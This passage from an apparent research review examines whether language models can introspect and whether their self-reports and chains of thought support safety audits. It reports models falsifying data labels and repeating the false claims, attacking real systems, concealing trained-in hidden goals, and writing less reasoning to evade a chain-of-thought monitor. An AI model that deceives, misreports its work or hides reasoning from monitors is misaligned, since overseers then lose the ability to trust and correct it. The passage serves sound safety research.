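These figures are encouraging, but they probably overstate how well the internal methods work. The auditor working from outputs couldn't choose its own prompts, so it missed many flaws that the other methods could then find. Because no auditor worked from neuron readings alone, the experiment can't show whether the two kinds of error are independent. The flaws were also planted, and the auditor could compare each model with its original.

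The two kinds of test probably share some blind spots. Investigators often use the same prompts for both, and if those prompts never trigger a mechanism, it won't show up in the outputs or, usually, in the activations. Comparing a model's weights with an earlier version's is less prone to this problem. Developers also increasingly use a language model to write the test prompts, read the descriptions of activations and judge the results. If that model doesn't detect some kind of misconduct, both tests may miss it. A model trained to hide a flaw may also hide it from both tests, as happened in the 2025 auditing game on sandbagging.

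However, the two kinds of test don't make all the same mistakes. With Opus 4.6, descriptions of activations and the model's own writing each revealed suspicions that it was being tested which the other missed. But recognising a test is not a flaw, and a model may represent that recognition much more openly than a goal it had learned to hide.

For serious natural flaws, the public evidence is little more than single cases. The most informative is the recklessness that led Mythos 5 to attack real systems, which behavioural tests missed before release. Even when Anthropic re-examined the incident knowing what had happened, its analyses of activations were only weakly suggestive, so internal methods would probably have missed the flaw too.

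## Can a model detect and report its own internal states?

Asking a model what is happening inside it might be an easier way to find out. A self-report, which is what a model says about its own states, reasons or dispositions, takes almost no effort to obtain, but it can be wrong. When asked how it had added two numbers, Claude 3.5 Haiku described a method that its circuits did not use. A self-report counts as introspection only if it is accurate because it was caused by the internal state it describes.

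### Why conversation can't settle the question

Models learn from text in which people describe their own thoughts and feelings, so a model can give a convincing account of an inner life whether or not it has any access to its activations. Follow-up questions only produce more text of the same kind. Even a correct answer is weak evidence of such access. A model that describes itself as a transformer is right, but it probably learned this in training rather than by examining itself.

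Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study that Anthropic first published in 2025, sets four conditions for introspective awareness:

- accuracy: the description is true
- grounding: the description would change if the internal state changed
- internality: the model doesn't work out its state by reading what it has already written
- metacognitive representation: the model registers some fact about its state before or while reporting it, and doesn't just put the state into words

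If a researcher strengthens a model's representation of love and asks what it is thinking about, the model may answer "I am thinking about love" simply because the researcher has made the word "love" more likely. The answer is accurate and depends on the internal state, even though the model has not detected anything about itself. Lindsey therefore asked models whether they noticed an unexpected thought, since there is no obvious reason for a stronger representation of love to make "yes" a more likely answer. As Lindsey acknowledges, a "yes" is still only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation.

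### Adding a concept and asking about it

The technique is a form of steering called concept injection. With bread as the concept, it works as follows:

1. Record the activation at one layer just before the model answers "Tell me about bread."
2. Subtract the average activation for the same request about other words. The difference, v, represents bread.
3. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so in half of the trials. Then ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
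4. In injection trials, change the activation h at that layer to h + αv, from just before the question until the end of the answer. In control trials, add nothing.

The researcher knows which concept was injected and can check the model's report against it. Here, words such as "notice" and "detect" mean only that the model's answers depend on the injection. Lindsey takes no position on whether models have experiences.

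Lindsey tried 50 words on nine Claude models. A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent and claimed to detect a thought before naming the right concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials. None of the nine models claimed to detect anything in 100 control trials, though the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. The models had no list of possible words, so lucky guesses can't explain the result.

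The model reached the 20% rate only at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and the best injection strength; the rate was lower elsewhere. In most of the failures, the model reported detecting nothing. After one injection of "ocean", it denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm. Very strong injections produced garbled text or text that kept returning to the concept.

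The models also did much better when the prompt told them what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested it had recognised the injected concept.

### Thoughts, text and intentions

An injection might make a model misread its input. To test this, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence. The model then had to say what word it was thinking about or, in a separate run, copy the sentence exactly. All the models did both well above chance, so the injected concept had not replaced the text. Lindsey does not find this result very surprising, since different attention heads could retrieve the concept and the sentence. The result was also fragile, since removing the instruction "Answer immediately" made the Opus models perform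 much worse.

A third experiment used a prefill, text that a user writes into the model's side of the conversation. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, prefilled its reply with a random word such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Models usually called the word an accident. But when Lindsey injected the concept "bread" into the activations on the sentence, before the prefilled reply, Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as its own and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting "bread" after the reply, did not have the same effect.

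This is perhaps the most informative of the four experiments because nobody told the model about injections, and noticing words that a user has inserted into its responses is useful in ordinary conversations. The model's answer evidently depends on what its activations contained before the word appeared. The injection may only have made the sentence seem to be about bread, so that "bread" looked like a reasonable reply. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence, which makes this less likely but doesn't exclude it. Injection worked best at a layer just past the middle of the model and had no effect at the layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

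In the last experiment, which tested control, Lindsey asked models to write a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely their activations matched the vector for that word. The match was stronger than when the models were told not to think about the word, though it was often above the baseline in that case too. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect. The representation faded by the final layer in Opus 4.1 but not in the Claude 3 models. A model could do all this without being able to report anything about itself, and Lindsey says the ability may not require introspection.

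### Does an injection just make "yes" more likely?

Models normally answer "no" when asked about injected thoughts. If an injection made them more likely to say "yes" to everything, it would look like detection. Researchers can check this with an unrelated question whose answer is plainly "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater. For each question they calculate

shift = (logit of "yes" − logit of "no", with injection) − (the same difference without injection)

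Suppose an injection raises the difference from −6 to −2 on both the question about injected thoughts and the breathing question. The shift is 4 on each, so the result shows no particular sensitivity to the injection. If the difference on the breathing question instead rises only to −5.5, a shift of 0.5, most of the effect is specific to the question about injected thoughts.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that a general shift towards "yes" explained the whole effect in Llama-3.1-8B. But Lindsey found that injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. The objection therefore applies to at least one small model, but not to Opus 4.1, which had the best results.

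Questions about breathing underwater may be too different from questions about injected thoughts to reveal a narrower bias toward saying "yes". In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) therefore asked different questions while keeping most of the wording about injections. At many layers, Qwen3-235B claimed that another model had received an injection about as often as it claimed this of itself. Even at one of the better layers, a strong injection led it to claim in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and to agree in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the better layers, it always said "yes" more often when asked about its own injected thoughts than when asked any of these other questions, so part of its apparent ability to detect injections is real, but the raw detection rate exaggerates it.

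Another test is to reverse the vector. If a concept triggers detection only because its vector points partly towards "yes", the reversed vector should push the model towards "no". Macar, Yang and colleagues (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026) took pairs of concepts that Gemma 3 27B detected easily and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions. In 23.3% of pairs, both directions triggered detection, which a single "yes" direction can't explain.

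Researchers can also avoid yes-or-no questions altogether. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, gave models ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to name the position or answer "none". A bias towards "yes" doesn't help it choose among ten positions, and because the researchers scored only the first token of the answer, the model couldn't draw on anything it had just written. These are the averages over six kinds of label:

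| Model | Right position after an injection | "None" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Guessing a position at random would be right 10% of the time. Accuracy was lower than that with random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors, presumably because the models mostly answered "none". This is strong evidence that even small models can use information about where an injection took place.

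These percentages overstate the models' ability, however, because Zou and colleagues used only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in an earlier round. The labels also mattered a lot. When they were digits in random order, Llama answered "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection.

### Detecting something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the injected-thoughts experiment with 821 concepts. Counting only coherent answers, Qwen3-235B claimed to detect a thought in up to 53.9% of trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the highest rates were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model raised a false alarm, but Qwen had only 30 control trials and Llama 50, so the experiment could easily have missed a false-alarm rate of several per cent.

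The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those guesses (74.8%) were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Both models tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant things.

Several further experiments separated detecting a thought from naming it. In the original prompt, the model acknowledges the instructions with "Ok". Lederman and Mahowald replaced this with the name of the concept they were about to inject. At one layer, this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8%, a larger gain than in detection at any layer. When they stopped injecting before the model began its answer, detection hardly changed, but at later layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct guesses also came later in the answer than wrong ones, after about 43 words compared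 with about 12 for injections at one layer.

These results suggest that the model detects that something is odd, guesses what it is, and sometimes arrives at the right word because the injection keeps pushing it towards that word. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with an influential 1977 account of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued that people often make up explanations for their own behaviour. If a model reports an unusual thought about bread, the claim that the thought is unusual deserves more trust than the claim that it is about bread. Any description of how the thought feels deserves even less trust, because nobody can check it.

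### A signal that fades before the answer

In the experiments above, the injection usually continues while the model answers. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts only during an earlier exchange with fixed wording, then removed the vector before asking the model about the injection. Any information about the injection had to come from the keys and values that attention had stored for the earlier tokens.

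With a plain question, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B barely responded. The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how a transformer could gain access to its earlier states and included the summary of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one. These are probabilities read from the logits, not shares of written answers, and on average "no" was still the likelier reply. Giving both kinds of trial equal weight, accuracy was

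(39.9% + 99.2%) / 2 ≈ 70%

where guessing gives 50%.

Meaningless filler of the same length helped much less, so the document's content mattered. But in Llama-3.3-70B, the document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Asking the Qwen model whether some concept seemed especially salient gave 68–84%, though a model could answer that correctly just because the concept was still active. A false story that the researchers had finetuned the model's weights worked about as well as the true one, so the model apparently couldn't identify the kind of intervention.

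Logit lens readings from intermediate layers showed why the plain question fails. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58–62 of 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in their larger models. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that it contains no information about an injection.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also checked whether injections change answers in general. Random noise had almost no effect, and neither did injections on plain factual questions. On factual questions that the model often got wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, injections shifted the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points. The largest shift on the question about injections was 39.1 points, but with some prompts the factual questions shifted more. Uncertainty about the answer may therefore explain part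 of the effect.

Given a list of nine concepts, the model could often pick the injected one. With the best prompt, it identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but never "cats" or "bread". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that this result is limited, because information can persist in the activations without the model recognising it as the result of an injection. The result therefore need not conflict with the finding that models can't recognise what they have detected.

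### Evidence carriers and gates

Macar and colleagues traced detection in Gemma 3 27B using transcoder features. They found a group of "gate" features in later layers that promote the answer "no". The main gate is most active when there is no injection. Earlier features, which they call evidence carriers, respond to injections in particular directions. For instance, some respond to geological terms and become more active when the injected concept is granite. When enough evidence carriers are active, they suppress the gates and the model can answer "yes".

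Interventions support this account. When the researchers returned the gates to their normal activations during injection trials, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' activations from injection trials into runs without an injection, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. So the gates are largely necessary for detection and partly sufficient. The role of the evidence carriers is much harder to establish. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and removing the most important ones reduced detection only modestly, although removing all of them roughly doubled the main gate's activation.

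Macar and colleagues found no single attention head that mattered much, but Zou and colleagues found that changing 32 heads could control whether a model named any position, and that one or two heads in a later layer helped determine which one. Redirecting those later heads to a different token often made the model name that token's position. The two studies used different models, but their tasks probably explain much of the difference in results. Naming a position requires information about where the injection took place, and only attention can move that information to the end of the prompt.

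The ability to detect injected thoughts appears after pretraining. Gemma's base model reported detecting a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and about as often in trials with one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published versions from each stage of training, the ability appeared with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. In a controlled comparison, the detection rate was 14.4 percentage points above the false alarm rate after DPO, but 13.5 points below it after training only on the better answers. DPO must partly teach the model to answer "no" by default, since false alarms almost disappeared. It is unknown why DPO also leaves the model able to answer "yes" when a thought has been injected.

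Two changes made Gemma report injections much more often. Removing the direction associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, but it also raised false alarms from zero to 7.3%. If half of all trials had an injection, about one in ten of the model's reports of an injection would be false. Macar and colleagues also trained a single vector, always present in the model, to encourage correct reports. They report that it improved detection by about 75% on concepts left out of the training, with no false alarms. They think the vector mainly makes the model more assertive in its reports and doesn't create a new mechanism.

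More training can make detection very reliable. Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Demitri Africa finetuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which then detected 95.5% of injections and identified 71.2% of concepts it had not been trained on, again with no false alarms. But Ferrara (2026) reports in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* that this skill carries over only to concepts whose vectors lie close to those used in training. Such a model may have learned only to recognise a family of similar vectors, rather than to examine its own states in general.

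### Noticing an injection or noticing something odd?

Even if an injection doesn't simply make "yes" more likely, it disturbs the model's computation and predictions, and the model may be responding to that disturbance. Random vectors are the usual control. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 detected none of them until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength used in the main tests, and even then it detected only 9 in 100. But a random vector may disturb the output less than a concept vector of the same length. As a stricter control, Ferrara adjusts the length of each random vector until it changes the next-token probabilities as much as the concept vector does.

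Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the model's state in the original experiment is unusual in exactly the trials that have an injection. A model that detects anything unusual would therefore score the same as one that detects changes to its activations, and random vectors can't solve this problem. Singh et al. added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and wanted to relate everything to it.

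When asked to choose between an injected thought and no intervention, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injection for prompts whose text had been manipulated. This alone is not strong evidence against introspection, because neither option described what had happened. But when Singh and colleagues added "manipulation of the text" as a third option, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly chose no intervention. Gemma 3 27B also failed the three-option version.

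Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the original experiment does not show that a model introspects in the strong sense of representing its own states as such. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation became too large would also detect injections, but nobody would call that self-monitoring. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly is a form of introspective access if the model's report depends on the internal change, doesn't rely on earlier output and isn't a direct translation of the change into words.

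The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it matters in practice. A model that can report only that something is odd could still alert a developer to a problem, but its report wouldn't reliably show whether the cause was a strange prompt or a change to its activations. Singh and colleagues tested only open models and don't claim that no model could pass. Opus 4.1 could copy a sentence while reporting an injected word, which suggests that it keeps text and injected concepts separate to some extent. However, nobody outside Anthropic can run the three-option test on it with real injections.

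### States that nobody injected

In nearly all of these experiments, the injected concept is unrelated to the conversation and much stronger than it would normally be. Ferrara tested something closer to a state that might matter. Earlier researchers had found a direction in open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other bodily sensations. Ferrara added this direction to three models, with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, while they did neutral tasks, then asked them what had changed. To control for clues in the models' own writing, Ferrara paired each report with one from the same model given the same text without the injection.

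The models almost never reported the injection, and the 32-billion-parameter model named pain in none of 2,880 trials. The state still had large effects. When the same model had to choose between deleting the user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80–83% of trials with the pain direction and in 16–29% with the sadness direction. A probe distinguished pain from sadness in the activations with 98–100% accuracy at the point where the report began. After some training, the two smaller models reported the state correctly on every new task, so the information was available to them, but they did not use it in their reports by default.

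"Pain" may not be the right name for this state. When Ferrara had the models complete "I feel:", the pain direction produced words such as "guilty" and "worthless" but no words for physical pain, so a model that didn't choose "pain" was not clearly wrong. The 32-billion-parameter model was more clearly wrong when it reported in every main trial that nothing had changed. These models are much smaller than Opus 4.1, which might have done better.

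A researcher had still added the state. With natural states, nobody knows the right answer in advance, and the ability to detect injections may not help a model detect them. If detection works by noticing activations that don't fit the context, as the evidence from Gemma suggests, it should work worst on states that do fit. For example, if a model suspects a test because its prompt looks like one, that suspicion fits the context. Macar and colleagues say it is uncertain whether better reports of injections predict better reports of other internal states, such as deception.

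Goals and dispositions are even further from what these experiments test. An injection changes the activations for one conversation, so they can be compared with the model's normal state. A goal that a model acquired in training is part of its weights and can influence every conversation. The resulting activations are normal for that model, so a mechanism that responds to departures from normal would not detect the goal.

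## Can a model's account of itself be used as assurance?

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "What is 36+59?" with "95". Lindsey and colleagues traced this answer to two parallel paths whose results combine to give 95. One path estimates the size of the sum, using features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 to activate a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other works out only the last digit, using features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 to activate a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

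The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, the method schools teach. The graph showed no such procedure. Attribution graphs leave things out, so this doesn't prove that the model never carries a digit. However, an intervention supports the last-digit path. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active when the model predicts the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1995, or 1959 plus 36. Replacing that feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. The model's account is partly right, because the 6 and the 9 do determine the last digit.

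Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the different ways a model learns to add and to explain addition. It learns to explain addition by imitating the many explanations in its training text. The method it uses to add comes from weight adjustments that made its answers more accurate, and nobody has written a description of that method for it to imitate. Ordinary training never compares the explanation with the model's circuits, so it doesn't penalize a wrong explanation that reads like the ones people write.

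A model's error about whether it carried the 1 is harmless, but developers would like to rely on self-reports for more serious matters, such as why a model took an action or whether it would ever sabotage its overseers. The reliability of a self-report depends partly on whether the model is explaining a past answer, writing out its reasoning before it answers, or predicting its own behaviour.

### Explaining an answer afterwards

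In 2023 Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions in which the correct answer was always the first option. The models then favoured the first option. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), when the researchers asked the models to explain their choices, they generally gave plausible reasons and did not mention the pattern.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, measured this kind of error more precisely. They gave the open model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint, such as "Hint: A", and asked whether its answer would change without the hint and, if so, to what. Then they removed the hint and checked its answer. They chose the questions so that removing the hint changed the answer in about half of them, but Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. It correctly predicted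 the answer it gave without the hint in 96.4% of the cases where the hint had made no difference, and in 10.3% of the cases where it had.

A model with this bias can look accurate overall. If hints changed only one answer in ten, Qwen would be right about 88% of the time at these rates (0.9 × 96.4% + 0.1 × 10.3%), even though it would miss about 90% of the cases in which a hint changed its answer.

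Models also sometimes give false accounts of their own misconduct. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the evaluation group Apollo Research tested it on a simulated research task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But when asked follow-up questions, Astra repeated the false claims to a person or didn't correct them in some of its answers. Misconduct this rare is hard to find by sampling, so honest answers would have been especially useful.

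### Reasoning written before the answer

There is more reason to expect a chain of thought to be accurate, because the model can use what it has already written. If a problem is too hard for the model to solve through internal computation alone, some of the work has to pass through the text. But the model may write steps it doesn't need and may leave out things that influence its answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues planted hints about the answer in prompts and checked whether models acknowledged using them. The models that used the hints said so in only a minority of their reasoning traces. No trace can list everything that affected an answer, so an omission doesn't necessarily make a trace false. But anyone who read those traces to find out what had influenced the model would usually have missed the hint.

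OpenAI now runs similar tests before releasing a model. In these tests a second model, the monitor, reads the first model's chain of thought and tries to work out something about its behaviour, such as whether a change to the prompt affected its answer. The score depends on how many true cases the monitor catches and how many innocent ones it clears:

g-mean² = (share of true cases caught) × (share of innocent cases cleared)

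A monitor that flags 80% of true cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

By this measure, OpenAI found Astra's chain of thought less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths. The main reason is that Astra's reasoning is shorter, more often empty, and often lacks the evidence a monitor needs. The gap narrows when the two models write the same amount, but doesn't close on every test. In one test about health queries, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a reason that seemed unrelated to the change. Astra's final answers cited the change more often than Sol's did, so its chain of thought was not always more revealing than its final answer.

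OpenAI also measured how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. Each task combined an ordinary exam question with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to avoid certain words. These are the results for reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long:

| Model | Share of chains of thought that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
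| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. The text of its reasoning contributed nothing to that answer.

A model with this much control could hide its reasoning if it had an incentive to. OpenAI tested this by instructing Astra to attack a decoy system. When the prompt didn't mention monitoring, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. OpenAI then added a message telling Astra that such a monitor was in use, without asking it to hide anything. The monitor caught substantially fewer attacks because Astra wrote much less reasoning, and none in some successful attacks. A monitor that also had access to Astra's actions still caught every successful attack.

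The evidence is less alarming for tasks that require a lot of reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, so it can probably hide only the reasoning it can do without writing. But this ability is growing. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task Astra can complete without a chain of thought may have increased about tenfold, and Lindsey reports the same trend for Claude Mythos 5.2. A harmless chain of thought is weak evidence of what a model is doing on any task it could complete without one.

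Researchers have begun to check written reasoning against the model's internals. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, do so one sentence at a time:

1. They select a few tokens in the sentence where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what came next.
2. They trace a small circuit behind those tokens and summarise it as a list of numbers.
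3. They summarise the sentence itself by averaging the model's activations on its tokens.
4. They connect the sentences of the whole trace into two graphs, one from the circuits and one from the averages, and measure how far the graphs differ.

The method treats a large difference as a sign that the reasoning is unfaithful. It beat earlier detectors on four datasets, but the labels in those datasets come from signs of unfaithfulness that an observer can see, so the result shows that the method agrees with such observers. It is unclear whether the method would detect a trace like Astra's health answers, where the written reason looks sensible.

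### "I would not do that"

Researchers can easily check a model's prediction about its own behaviour when they can put the model in the situation described. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models about the answers they would give to hypothetical prompts, for example whether they would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They then gave the models the actual prompts in separate conversations.

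Without special training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Training on 30,000 examples raised GPT-4o's average accuracy on new datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%. The models still had trouble predicting long outputs, such as a story, and they did not improve at related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves. The behaviour that worries safety researchers mostly occurs in long tasks, where these predictions failed.

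Models sometimes describe their own tendencies more accurately when researchers have trained those tendencies into them. In one study, models that had learned to write insecure code described their code as insecure, although they had not been trained to describe it. Singh and colleagues discuss another experiment, in which researchers finetuned two models to choose between options by applying randomly chosen weights to their attributes. The models' answers about how much each attribute mattered to them correlated with their real weights at 0.54 and 0.50. Models without the finetuning could not guess these weights, and their answers correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01.

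A correlation of 0.54 means that the answers accounted for about 29% of the variation in the weights (0.54²), so the reports were informative but often well off. Singh and colleagues add that the finetuning may have taught the models a fact about themselves that they later recalled, as a person might recall their blood type. Such a report would be accurate as long as the stored fact was correct and up to date.

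What a model says about an action may also not determine whether it takes that action. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Claude Mythos 5 launched attacks that it said, when asked, would harm real people.

Researchers can measure the accuracy of a model's statements about its own behaviour only in situations they can stage, where they could watch what the model does instead. The statements would be most useful for assurance in situations that researchers can't stage, for example because the model would recognise the test or because nobody knows what would trigger the behaviour. Accurate statements about choices between short-term and long-term options don't show that the model's statements are reliable in those situations.

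### Does a model know itself better than an observer could?

The privileged access hypothesis holds that a language model can know things about itself that an equally informed observer cannot. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains what philosophers call privileged access with the example of hunger. People know whether they are hungry without looking for evidence, while others have to infer it from their faces or words. If the hypothesis is false, a developer might as well ask another model that has not been trained to speak well of the first.

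A correct self-report is not enough to establish privileged access. Researchers had found that a model could correctly name its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the program picks each token, after writing a sentence. But a model that has just written a "factual" sentence generally reports a low temperature, which anyone could guess from the request. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) found in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that models were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models. They argue that a process should count as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

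Binder and colleagues compared how well a model predicts its own behaviour with how well another model predicts it. They trained Llama 70B to predict its own behaviour, then trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. Llama's predictions were 17 percentage points more accurate, although GPT-4o was the generally stronger model. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might work out the start of its answer internally and report on the result, which another model couldn't do.

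Li and colleagues extended the comparison to a model's internals by training two models to predict how Qwen3-8B's output would change after an intervention. A prediction counted as correct only if it was right about both whether the output would change and what it would become.

| Intervention on Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | Qwen3-8B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing an activation | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
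| Removing a hint from the prompt | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Again the model did best at explaining itself, though the last column shows that it could barely do so before training. Even the trained version isn't strictly explaining itself, because training changes its weights and the answers it has to predict come from the original model.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) raises the main objection to both studies. Models differ in training data and tendencies, so one may predict itself better than another model does simply because it resembles itself more closely. To separate resemblance from self-access, a researcher needs an almost identical comparison model.

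Song and colleagues used grammar, where they could measure what a model "knows" without asking it. For two sentences that differ only in a detail that makes one of them ungrammatical, they calculated

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the whole sentence. They also asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it preferred each answer. If a model can consult its own knowledge of grammar, its answers should match its own direct preferences better than they match those of a near-twin.

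Suppose a model's answers have a correlation of 0.40 with its own direct preferences, 0.25 with those of an unrelated model, and 0.40 with those of a near-twin. The resemblance between the twins then explains the whole advantage over the unrelated model, so that advantage is not evidence of self-access.

Across 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, a model's answers matched its own preferences no better than they matched those of its close relatives. Some of these relatives were versions of the same model that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training. Only unrelated models differed significantly. The match between answers and preferences was also weak, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

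Li and colleagues' own results partly support this objection. In another of their tasks, models described what activates features of Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own features and the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, which is not a significant difference. The unrelated Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B rose from 63.9 to 74.1 when the researchers first learned a mapping between its activations and those of Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues say that similar activations probably explain how well a model does at this task.

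Song and colleagues tested models without special training, whereas the positive results required it, so the studies don't flatly contradict one another. The grammar study also didn't test whether a trained model would predict its own behaviour better than a trained near-twin could. Concept injection largely avoids the problem of resemblance, since the prompt doesn't reveal which concept the researchers added, but the best models passed Lindsey's test in only about 20% of trials. Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but neither universal nor reliable. This seems right, and such limited access doesn't justify trusting a model's account of something nobody can check.

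### Training a model to sound safe

Even if a model had excellent access to its own states, its account of them would reflect what it was trained to say. Developers train models to describe themselves in particular ways, and a company would be unlikely to release a model that told customers it might betray them.

If a developer trains models to answer "no" when asked about hidden goals, a model with a hidden goal and a model without one will both say no, and the answer no longer distinguishes them. If 99% of models without hidden goals and 98% of models with them say no, the answer barely changes the estimated chance that a model has one. A model with a hidden goal may have learned "I have no hidden goals" as the usual reply to that question, without any intent to deceive, in the same way that Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to say "I carried the 1".

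For its 2025 auditing game, Anthropic deliberately trained a model to conceal its goal. The training changed what the model said about the goal but did not remove the goal itself. Some evidence suggests that ordinary training can also suppress accurate reports. For instance, Gemma 3 27B reported injected thoughts far more often after Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusals.

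Binder et al. and Li et al. showed that training can also make a model's reports about itself more accurate. Both groups trained models to match something they had measured, such as what the model did when they removed a hint. A developer asking about hidden goals has no measured answer to train towards, so it can reward only the answer it hopes is true.

Li and colleagues also mention the possibility of training a model's behaviour to match its descriptions of itself. A model that describes itself as ignoring hints would then learn to ignore them. This would make more of its statements true, but only in situations that occur in training. The developer would still have to find out whether the model's behaviour had changed in other situations, or only its descriptions of that behaviour.

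Avoiding direct training on a model's report may not keep it reliable either. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of Astra's chain of thought. Yet the model's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, and the company doesn't know why. It found only that this control increased as the model got better at solving problems without written reasoning.

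### When a self-report can count as evidence

The case for using self-reports anyway is strongest for chains of thought. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read a model's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that could see only its actions. Some misconduct is very hard to recognise from actions alone. For example, a model that fails a test on purpose may give the same answers as one that lacks the ability, but its written reasoning may show that the failure was deliberate.

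Self-reports are also much more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. In the example above, 2% of flawed models and 1% of sound ones admit to a hidden goal, so an admission doubles the odds of a flaw, while a denial lowers them by only about 1%. An admission may be false, but it gives investigators something specific to look for, and an explanation of a past action can do the same. This evidence is worth keeping even though models often get their explanations wrong.

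A self-report can support a claim that a model is safe only if its error rates are known separately for the cases that matter. An overall accuracy of 88% would have hidden that Qwen missed almost every influential hint. A developer who wants to rely on "I did not use the hint" needs to know how often the model says this when it did use the hint. The error rates must also come from the same kind of question as the one the self-report answers, because a model that can predict the second letter of its output may be unable to report its long-term aims accurately.

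A report should also change when the state it describes changes, and only then. This can be tested by intervention. In one such experiment, Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour, then finetuned it to behave differently without training it on any statements about the new behaviour. Its predictions followed the new behaviour, which suggests that it wasn't just repeating old facts about itself.

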